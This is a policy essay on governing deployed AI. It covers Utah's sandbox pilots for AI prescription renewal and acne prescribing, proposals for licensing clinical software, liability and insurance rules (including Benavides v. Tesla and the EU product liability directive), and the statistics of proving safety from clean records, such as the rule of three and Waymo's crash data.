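Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. Agreement is a weak measure when most requests are medically appropriate. If physicians would refuse 3 of every 100 requests, a program that approved everything would also agree with them 97% of the time, but it would miss every patient who needed a doctor. Doctronic's software does not approve everything, but the 97% figure doesn't measure how well it identifies dangerous cases. The contract's separate agreement rates for approvals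 and refusals are more informative.

The state's slides include a better comparison, showing that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. Utah now expects sandbox companies to publish both rates every quarter, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. Even this comparison counts two doctors as correct when they make the same mistake.

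Ten volunteer clinicians have begun to review Doctronic's data for the state. Among the renewals that doctors have reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns on which both reviewers disagreed with the AI. The published summary does not include the total number reviewed, so the rate of such concerns is unknown. It also does not report whether those patients were harmed.

The evidence from before the launch was about a different task from renewing prescriptions. Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which its AI and the clinician chose the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatments in 99.2%. The company's chief executive and a co-founder helped write the study. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, whereas the hard part of a renewal is noticing when an old treatment no longer suits the patient.

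### Nolla and the first prescription

Nolla's AI examines photographs of a patient's face, diagnoses acne and prescribes a treatment. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The one-year Utah pilot began on 5 October 2026 and is limited to adults and to topical treatments, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. The system must turn away or refer patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne, and it can choose only from pre-approved treatment plans.

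ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The office's FAQ page describes a stricter first stage, in which two independent physicians approve each prescription. To advance, the software must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a condition that should have stopped it from prescribing. Nolla puts its own agreement rate with clinicians at just over 96%, only slightly above the minimum.

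Nolla's software has a harder job than Doctronic's because it has to make a diagnosis rather than start from a clinician's, but the drugs involved are safer. The wrong acne cream will usually cause irritation or do nothing, whereas a mistake with a blood thinner can kill. The office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. By that rule, the acne pilot is easier to defend than parts of Doctronic's drug list, even though it has attracted attention as the bolder experiment.

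In the newer pilots, a company must also notify the state within 24 hours of a severe adverse event or critical system failure and return to physician review of every case. Doctronic's original contract has no automatic return to full review, though the office could demand one or end the trial.

### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter recommending that the state immediately suspend Doctronic's program. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. They had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that every refill requires clinical judgement, and that patients who keep renewing without it may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, the family doctor Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, their history or situation has often changed.

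The state refused the next day. Officials pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and complained that it had acted outside a public meeting. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it was following the process as designed (*Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*).

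The officials' main argument was sound only for the first phase. A physician who approves each renewal can prevent the harm the board described, but the pilot is meant to test whether the software can work without that physician. Suspending the pilot in April would have protected few patients from unsupervised decisions, but it would have given the board a say before the riskier phases began.

Other medical groups took up the issue. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight, and eleven organisations sent their own letter in July. The state has since given the board a larger role, though still no veto. A working group of board members now sees new proposals before they are approved, and the slides include a request for help with about 40 of them. In October the state also announced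 outside evaluators, according to Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements*.

There are good reasons to hesitate before giving doctors the final decision. They know what a refill visit can catch, but they also stand to lose work to the software. The Supreme Court addressed this kind of conflict of interest in a case about North Carolina dentists who tried to stop shops from whitening teeth. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has a conflict too, because its mandate is to foster innovation as well as protect the public. Evaluators who are independent of both, and who can see individual cases, would do more for patients than moving the final decision from the office to doctors.

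### Who can waive which rule

Utah's office can set aside a professional rule only if the agency that regulates the profession also signs. The legislature gave both of them this power. A state cannot waive federal law, however. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, and that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

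Federal drug law lets a pharmacy dispense prescription medicines only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer them. Utah addresses this by putting a physician's name on every renewal. This is convincing while the physician checks each one, but less so in the last phase, when the physician may never see most of the renewals issued in their name.

Device law raises a separate problem. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it had FDA permission before the pilot began. The exclusion for decision support does not cover Nolla's system, because it analyses images. The exclusion is also hard to apply to Doctronic's system, which will eventually send prescriptions straight to pharmacies rather than recommend them for a professional to consider. UpDoc, whose program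 adjusts insulin within a clinician's plan, obtained FDA clearance.

Under its contract with Utah, Doctronic is responsible for getting any federal permission it needs. The pilot continues because the FDA has not intervened, but it still could. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe as a practitioner if the state had authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it, so Utah's consent alone would not be enough.

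### Proposals for a clinical AI licence

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that society had crossed a threshold by giving "something that is not human a medical license". Utah's office disagrees, saying in its FAQ that an agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks, and does not license anyone to practise a profession. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman and colleagues (2025) had already proposed licensing software openly. The software would take examinations, practise under supervision and then receive a licence that it had to renew.

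Licensing software is attractive for open-ended systems, which device review handles badly. Like these systems, a human doctor can't be tested on every patient they might meet, so medicine relies on examinations, years of observed work and the power to revoke a licence. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper borrows from this model but does not propose licensing software as a practitioner.

Other versions would work through state legislation. The Cicero Institute, a think tank that drafts bills for state legislatures, has written a model act for licensing clinical AI. Iowa legislators have considered such a proposal in House Study Bill 766, a draft for a committee to examine before it becomes a regular bill. Utah's slides include "physician licensure" among four possible long-term models. Under that model, the FDA would evaluate the software's training, the state would monitor a "digital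 residency", and the Division of Professional Licensing would enforce the rules afterwards.

Utah's division of labour between the FDA and the state has an advantage over licensing under state law alone. A state licence would not settle whether federal law regulates the software as a medical device, and a company might need a separate licence in every state, as doctors do. Fifty boards might then examine the same software, each with fewer technical staff than the FDA. A purely federal licence would avoid this repetition, but medical practice is mostly a matter for the states, which also handle complaints about doctors.

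The schemes also test different things. Doctronic's pilot measures the software's agreement with physicians on real requests. An examination tests medical knowledge before the software is used on patients, and supervised practice tests its conduct with them. These tests catch different faults, so a licence that required only an examination would lack the check on real requests that Utah's pilot provides.

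Software cannot pay damages, so a licensing law has to specify whether the developer, the clinic or a named physician pays when the software causes harm. Utah relies on the physician and the company's insurance. However, Nonalgorithmic reports that Jaiswal and colleagues found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any physician–patient relationship, capped damages and sent disputes to individual arbitration. The office now states on its FAQ page that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and the state's slides mention updated terms to clarify liability.

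A true licence would be harder to withdraw than a sandbox agreement. American courts generally treat a professional licence as a form of property, so a state must give the holder notice and a hearing before revoking it, although it can suspend the licence first in an emergency. Companies in Utah's sandbox have no property right in their permission, and the state office can stop a trial without giving a reason. A licence would give developers the certainty they need to invest, but patients would lose some of the protection that the office's power provides. A short licence term would restore part of that protection by requiring developers to return regularly with fresh evidence.

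### Testing the comparison with a junior doctor

A junior doctor passes examinations and then treats patients under supervision for years before practising alone. Supervised software may be a different program by the time it works alone. Doctronic plans to retrain its AI using clinical outcomes, and its contract does not restart the count of 250 when the model changes. Physicians could therefore approve 250 renewals by one version and release another to work alone. The office must approve amendments to the company's written protocol, but a model can change while the protocol stays the same.

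A licence would have to apply to a particular version of the software. After each update, the company could rerun a fixed set of test cases, some of them hidden from its engineers, and return to full physician review if the answers changed. Retesting software this often would cost little, though it would be impractical to retest a doctor after every article they read.

Every copy of a program also has the same faults, as in a robotaxi fleet. Suppose a program mishandles a drug interaction that affects one patient in 2,000. Its supervisors would probably see no case among 250 renewals, but the fault would affect about 100 patients in 200,000 renewals. A junior doctor with the same gap in knowledge might harm one person in a year. Once someone finds the fault, however, one correction repairs every copy. How soon that happens depends on how quickly reports of harm reach the developer, and this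 reporting is the weakest part of Doctronic's monitoring.

Exam scores give some indication of how well human doctors will treat patients. Norcini and colleagues (2014) studied foreign-trained doctors in Pennsylvania hospitals and found slightly lower death rates among the patients of those who scored higher on a clinical knowledge test. People who score well usually have other abilities too, such as noticing that a patient looks ill or admitting uncertainty. There is much less reason to expect these abilities in a high-scoring language model, which may have learned the answers to similar questions and little else that the test was meant to detect.

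Bean and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to about 1,300 people in Britain. Language models given the full text of the scenarios identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who described the same scenarios to those models in their own words identified one in fewer than 35%, no better than people using their usual sources. The participants left out important details, and the models did not always prompt for them. The study used models from 2024, and current ones are much more capable, but a written examination would still not measure whether they prompt users for the right information.

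Supervised practice is therefore the more useful part of the analogy, provided the supervisors are independent and see a wide enough range of patients. A hospital consultant can judge a junior doctor partly by how the junior handles the unexpected. Supervisors could test renewal software similarly by including patients whose records contain a hidden reason to refuse a renewal, and counting how many of them the software identifies.

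### What nurse practitioners can and cannot show

In its application, Doctronic presents its software as part of a longer history of relieving doctors of routine work, noting that Utah has extended prescribing powers to nurse practitioners, psychologists, pharmacists and physician assistants. Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced clinical training, are the best-studied precedent. Researchers have found lower prices for children's check-ups and have also examined the effects on patients' health.

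Mundinger and colleagues (2000) randomly assigned 1,316 patients in New York to either nurse practitioners or physicians with the same authority and responsibilities. After six months, the two groups were about equally healthy. Alexander and Schnell (2019) found that mental health improved in places that let nurse practitioners prescribe independently, particularly where care had been scarce. These results support the argument that a professional monopoly can keep people from getting treatment that would help them.

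The evidence from emergency care is less favourable. Chan and Chen (2022) compared nurse practitioners with physicians at 44 emergency departments for veterans, where it was nearly random which of the two a patient saw. Nurse practitioners kept patients about 11% longer, and their patients had about 20% more preventable hospital stays in the following month. The variation within each profession was larger than the difference between the two. In random pairings, the nurse practitioner did better than the physician 38% of the time.

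These studies are evidence against assuming that only a doctor can do a doctor's task, but they don't show that any given AI program can do it, because nurse practitioners are trained clinicians who can examine the patient. Utah could test the software in a similar way, by randomly assigning renewal requests to it or to ordinary clinics and comparing hospital visits, missed doses and deaths. Doctronic's contract does not require a comparison group.

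## Liability and insurance as conditions of deployment

Utah's waivers do not affect a patient's right to compensation. Someone harmed by a wrongly renewed prescription can still sue Doctronic, which has malpractice insurance, even though the state allowed its software to issue the renewal. Driver assistance and general chatbots need no permit, so liability for harm is one of the main legal restraints on the companies that sell them.

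### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose a hotel buys a self-steering cleaning robot, and it runs into a guest and breaks her ankle. What she must prove depends on the kind of claim the law allows her to bring.

A person who sues for negligence after a hotel's robot injures her must show that someone owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and injured her as a result. She might win against the hotel if its staff ran the robot in a crowded lobby although the manual said to use it at night. If the staff followed the manual, she would have to look for carelessness by the manufacturer, such as a skipped test, and the manufacturer would have most of the evidence in its files.

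In a product liability claim, she must show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out the two tests Florida's courts use for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, she must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk, such as a bumper that cuts the motor on contact. That can be difficult with software that learned its behaviour from data, because even its engineers may not know which change would have prevented the accident.

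Under full strict liability, a person injured by a robot would only have to show that the robot caused the injury. Lawyers often call product liability strict because the claimant need not prove carelessness, but the claimant still has to prove a defect. Full strict liability covers only a few activities, such as blasting with explosives.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) compares the incentives that the two rules create. Applied to a hotel robot, its analysis implies that a hotel that can escape liability for negligence by taking reasonable care has no legal reason to run the robot for fewer hours, even if careful use still injures someone now and then. Under strict liability the hotel pays for those injuries too, so it has a reason to stop using the robot if they cost more than the robot saves.

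### Damages as a price

A firm that may have to pay for harm can treat expected damages as a cost of deployment. That cost is roughly

p × s × min(H, A),

where p is the probability of the harm, s is the chance that the victims sue and win, H is the size of the harm, and A is the most the firm can pay, counting its assets and insurance. If the cost exceeds the expected profit, the firm has a reason to make the product safer or keep it off the market.

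The formula also shows why the price can be far too low. Take an uninsured firm with $50 million in assets, whose product has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year. The firm can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $500,000 a year, even if the victims are certain to win. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year and halves the risk would cut the expected harm by $5 million a year but the firm's expected loss by only $250,000, so a firm that considered only its own losses would leave it out.

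Compulsory insurance narrows this gap but may not close it. With a $200 million policy, the firm could pay up to $250 million, and halving the risk would be worth $1.25 million a year to the firm and its insurer, which is still less than the safeguard costs. The firm would gain the insurer's share of the saving only if the insurer lowered the premium after checking that the safeguard worked.

Where insurance is compulsory, an insurer's refusal can stop a use of AI that no authority has forbidden. California requires a company to show that it can pay $5 million in damages before it runs autonomous vehicles, and Texas requires driverless vehicles to be insured. Private contracts often have the same effect, since landlords, lenders and large customers commonly require proof of insurance. A rich company may be able to insure itself, but a small one may have to abandon the project. A company that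 is refused insurance normally has no right to a hearing like the one California gives a robotaxi operator that loses part of its permit.

### Shavell's four tests

In a later paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) asked when society should rely on lawsuits and when it should regulate in advance. He identified four considerations. Liability works better if the people running an activity know its risks better than a regulator does, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. It works badly if those people could not pay for the harm, or if victims are unlikely to sue because the injury is slow to appear or hard to trace. Liability also tends to cost less to administer, because courts become involved only after someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to check careful and careless firms alike.

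A robotaxi fleet does fairly well on these tests. The operator knows its software better than any official does, and Waymo belongs to Alphabet, which could pay for almost any crash. An injured pedestrian knows which car was responsible, and its sensors have recorded the collision. Courts and insurers settle crash claims routinely, although a dispute over faulty software would cost more. However, liability does not cover near misses. When three Waymo cars entered a freeway closure near Burlingame, the company said nobody was hurt, so there was no injury to sue over, but the DMV could still act.

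The case for review before deployment is stronger when an AI system prescribes drugs. If the system injures many patients, a start-up may be unable to pay damages above its insurance limit. A patient whose heart failure slowly worsens may blame the disease and never suspect the prescription the system renewed. If the patient does sue, expert witnesses will have to argue over whether a doctor would have caught the problem. The company knows how its software works but may not learn what happens to patients afterwards, so it may not understand the risk much better than a medical regulator does.

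Liability works least well for an AI agent that anyone can download. The developer cannot know what thousands of strangers will do with it. The person who runs it may have no money or live abroad, and a victim whose bank account the agent empties may never find out who ran it or which model it used. Requiring each user to hold a permit would also be hard to enforce, because an authority would have to find the same people.

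In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) concluded that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. Regulators set rules without full knowledge of the risk, and injurers give too little weight to harm if they may never be sued for it or may be unable to pay for it. A minimum standard can constrain firms with few assets to lose, while liability gives richer firms a reason to take more care than the standard requires.

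### Benavides v. Tesla

The most important American test of liability for driver assistance began with a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

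In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. According to Mishra, this was the first federal jury verdict over a fatal accident involving Autopilot. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

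The judge had dismissed some claims before the trial, including one for a manufacturing defect. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by a law firm that defends such cases, explains that the central issues at trial were Autopilot's design and whether Tesla's marketing had suggested that it could do more than it safely could. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had software limits on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. A jury that accepts this theory can in effect limit how a driver-assistance system may be used, even though California's permit rules do not apply to such systems.

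Tesla appealed after the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in a brief supporting Tesla that the missing features were not industry custom in 2019 and that no car on sale then could have prevented the crash. It adds that wider automatic braking can make a car stop for obstacles that aren't there and get hit from behind. The braking argument is fair, but the one about custom is weaker because General Motors had been selling a system since 2017 that worked only on mapped freeways and monitored the driver with a camera. It is harder to say whether such features would have saved Benavides, because McGee was pressing the accelerator and overriding the car's speed control.

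Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed their own brief on 9 July. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026) reports that they want the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, which would reduce the amount Tesla owes to about $170 million. Legislators can also raise or lower the cost of liability for companies that deploy these systems. A Florida bill to restrict the liability of companies that make driving systems died in committee in March, but its sponsor could reintroduce it.

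Tesla has since settled other cases, including one over a death in Arizona in 2023 (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*) and one over a driver-assistance crash, also in 2023 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). A settlement pays the family without a public finding on whether the product was defective. The Benavides case did produce public evidence, including crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. An independent researcher recovered the data, and the judge penalised Tesla for "willful" violations.

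More than six years passed between the crash and the verdict, and Tesla kept selling cars with the system during that time. By contrast, California's DMV restricted Waymo six days after the incident near Burlingame. It is also hard to tell whether the verdict changed Tesla's designs, because regulators were pressing the company over the same issues.

### Chatbots and Europe's new rules

American law has not fully settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, over the death of her teenage son. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

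That same month Kentucky sued the company under the state's consumer protection law, alleging that its chatbots had exposed children to sexual content and encouraged self-harm. Kentucky can seek penalties and a court order to change the product without waiting for a family to sue. Such suits partly address Shavell's concern about victims who never go to court. But they depend on an attorney general's priorities and budget, and penalties paid to the state do not compensate the victims.

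The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. A chatbot on sale in November 2026 might therefore come under the new rules after a major retraining.

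The injured person still has to prove a defect, the damage and a link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to do so, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption. The hotel guest could use these rules against the robot's manufacturer without having to find the faulty line of code.

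A company also remains responsible for software updates under its control, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety. It cannot exclude its liability through a contract, such as the earlier terms of service in which Doctronic tried to limit what patients could claim. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer.

The directive covers death, physical and psychological injury, and damage to private property and data, but a person who only loses money by following a chatbot's legal advice has no claim under it. Only individuals can claim, which excludes companies such as the insurer in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes an agent for free may therefore owe nothing under the directive, although a company that builds the agent into a product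 it sells is liable for the defects.

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people sue for harm caused by someone's fault in making or using an AI system. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume, in some cases, that the fault had led to the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against careless users, or for purely financial loss, therefore still depend mainly on the law of each member state.

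### Insurers' AI exclusions

Business liability policies traditionally did not mention AI, so insurers could have to pay for a risk they had never priced. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the American market, published forms that exclude generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a count of state filings up to 31 July 2026 found 4,078 records of such exclusions, up from none a year earlier. Of these, 2,369 were already in force.

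By April, Chubb, Travelers and AIG were among the insurers that had filed to use ISO's generative AI exclusions, according to Rosanes (2026) in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. The headline overstates the figures, because a filing lets an insurer use the wording in a state but does not show how many policies contain it. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms, told Carrier Management (2026) that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. He defended the forms, saying that without exclusions some insurers might refuse a customer's business altogether.

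Verisk's general liability exclusions for generative AI require only that the harm arise out of generative AI, so a builder who used it for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim to which the estimate contributed. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which includes any system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". An insurer might argue that a screening program whose only output is a recommendation to see a specialist meets this definition.

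When insurers began excluding cyberattacks from ordinary policies, a business could buy separate cyber insurance. Rosanes reports that the standard, state-regulated market does not yet offer a replacement for the cover that AI exclusions remove. A small firm whose customers demand full liability cover may have to give up a lawful AI tool, or use it without that cover and risk its customers finding out. The gap may not last. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers now state that they cover AI, and some American ones may decide to charge for the risk instead of excluding it.

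An insurer's refusal to cover a use of AI is weak evidence that the use is dangerous. Insurers price risks from past claims, but most AI lawsuits so far have been about issues such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, so they provide little information about how often AI injures people. An insurer may refuse because it cannot estimate the odds. It may also offer cheap cover for a harmful use if the victims are unlikely to sue, because it considers what its customer will have to pay rather than the total harm.

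### When approval blocks a claim

Regulatory approval can also reduce a company's liability. Charles Riegel sued Medtronic after its catheter ruptured in his coronary artery during heart surgery. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled eight to one that federal law barred his claims because the FDA had given the catheter premarket approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* explains that the ruling blocks claims over design, testing, labelling and other matters if they would impose requirements "different from, or in addition to" the FDA's. A patient may still be able to sue a manufacturer that broke the FDA's requirements.

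Few AI devices have this protection, because nearly all of them reached the market through the 510(k) route. According to LexPlug's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, that route does not block claims in the same way. Manufacturers that submit to the deeper review therefore get stronger protection from claims, which is a sensible exchange and gives some manufacturers a reason to choose that review.

### Britain's allocation of responsibility

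Under a 2018 British Act, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle compensates people injured while the vehicle is driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured cyclist, for example, does not have to prove that the software was defective before being paid. Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* calls this the "single insurer" model, because one policy covers both the driver and any other victim.

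The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires each authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the state for how the vehicle drives. A person in the car who could take control is the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. Movemnt's *Will the Automated Vehicles Act bring scalable vehicle autonomy within sight* explains that this immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. According to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a licensed operator must oversee the journey if nobody on board is expected to take over.

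Most of these provisions need further regulations before they take effect, so there is no British record to judge them by. As written, they remove the ambiguity that Tesla and McGee fought over, because an authorised British manufacturer could not blame a user for failing to watch the road while the car was driving itself. Handing control back to the user will still cause disputes, for instance over whether ten seconds is long enough for someone reading an email to understand a complicated junction.

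### Whether permission should protect a company

The majority in *Riegel* argued that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped, while the FDA must weigh both. Different juries may also demand incompatible designs. A developer that has disclosed its evidence and passed a strict review can reasonably object if a court later applies another standard. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that large awards act as an "innovation tax" and may lead companies to abandon features that would save lives.

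One argument against barring lawsuits over approved products is that an approval reflects what officials knew when they gave it. A manufacturer that later discovers a safer design has less financial reason to adopt it if nobody can sue over the old one. Lawsuits can also uncover facts that regulators missed, as the search for Tesla's crash data showed. If a claim is barred, the injured person bears the loss. Barring claims also gives up liability, one of Shavell's two imperfect controls, and relies entirely on the other, regulation.

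These objections are especially strong for software that changes after approval. The European Union allows only a narrow defence, under which the company must prove that a legal requirement caused the defect, not just that it obeyed the safety rules.

A permit to deploy AI could limit a company's liability without leaving victims unpaid. Since 1988 the United States has restricted lawsuits against vaccine makers while compensating injured people from a fund financed by a tax on each dose. A similar scheme for AI could limit protection to the version that officials reviewed, used within its permitted scope, and require the company to have disclosed the faults it knew about. The fund would have to be large enough to pay for a serious failure affecting many people at once, which is more likely with identical copies of a program than with vaccines made in separate batches.

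## How much evidence a permit requires and what delay costs

Protecting an approved version of a program from lawsuits makes sense only if officials had good evidence when they approved it. But gathering more evidence takes time, during which people go without a system that may be better than what they have. Part of this trade-off can be calculated.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a program gets through n trials without a serious failure. If it has a chance p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make the clean record less than 5% likely. The highest value they cannot rule out makes (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05, so

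p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Drug-safety specialists call this approximation the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial suffered.

By this measure, the first thresholds in Utah and California are low. If physicians find no serious error in 250 of Doctronic's renewals, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%. With none among the first 100 patients of Nolla's acne service, the rate could be as high as about 3%. A robotaxi that completes 50,000 test miles without an injury could still injure someone as often as every 16,700 miles. American drivers have one reported injury in about 1.3 million miles, so the test cannot rule out an injury rate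 nearly 80 times theirs.

These figures are upper limits, so a program with a clean record may fail far less often than its limit. But the limit is too optimistic if failures could have gone unnoticed. For example, a physician who reviews a prescription renewal on the day of the request cannot see the bleeding it causes three weeks later. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long.

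The count should also include only trials that could have exposed the fault. Nolla's software must never miss a condition that should stop it from prescribing. If 10 of its first 100 patients have such a condition and the software catches all 10, it could still miss 26% of such conditions in general.

### Counting deaths on the road

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, applied the same formula to driverless cars. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need

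n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Injuries are so much more common that 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough for them.

The calculation assumes that every mile is equally informative, that the cars' death rate stays constant, and that the human rate is fixed and exactly known. The human rate fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The human average is also a debatable target. Goodall (2021) points out that it includes drunk and distracted driving, so a car that only matches it is "somewhere between drunk and sober".

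In 2016, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by itself. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. At its pace of more than four million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in July.

That does not mean Waymo has passed the test, because its cars have been in fatal crashes. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) counted two fatal crashes in the first 127 million miles and noted that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. In one, a speeding Tesla hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco, one of which then bumped an empty, stationary Waymo. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

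The result can depend on whether such crashes count as failures. A 2026 report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans concluded that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. In *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, Miller (2026) objected that the San Francisco crash makes up a third of the statistical case. Without that crash, the ratio would be about 1.

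Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo's record of two fatal crashes in 127 million miles is worse than the American average of one death per 80 million miles. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because its count includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, while the national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. And with only two crashes, the 95% range for the underlying rate runs from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, so Waymo's cars could be much safer than human drivers or several times as deadly.

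Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, has estimated that about two billion miles would allow a clear comparison. At four million miles a week, Waymo would reach that total in about eight years, or sooner if its fleet keeps growing.

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets, a reduction of about 82%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, separately analyzed about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes.

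One possible flaw in the comparison is that empty cars have no passengers to hurt. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in the state carry no passenger. This probably accounts for only a little of the difference, because Waymo also has 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflates in any vehicle, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the back seat. The evidence is strong for injuries on city streets but limited for freeways, which Waymo leaves out of the comparison because it has driven so few miles on them.

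### What a safety case adds

A company applying for its first permit cannot have driven hundreds of millions of miles, so officials need another reason to believe its cars are safe. A safety case provides one by dividing the claim that a car is safe enough into smaller claims that reviewers can check. For work zones, the company might claim that the car never enters a closed lane. It could support this with tests of whether the sensors detect cones at night, simulations with cones knocked out of line, and trials on a closed track. A reviewer who doubts any part of this can ask for more evidence on that part.

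Simulation also lets a company study rare crashes without waiting for them to happen. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of each driver. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because the method tests the software on crashes that people cause, it cannot reveal a mistake that only software would make, such as driving into floodwater.

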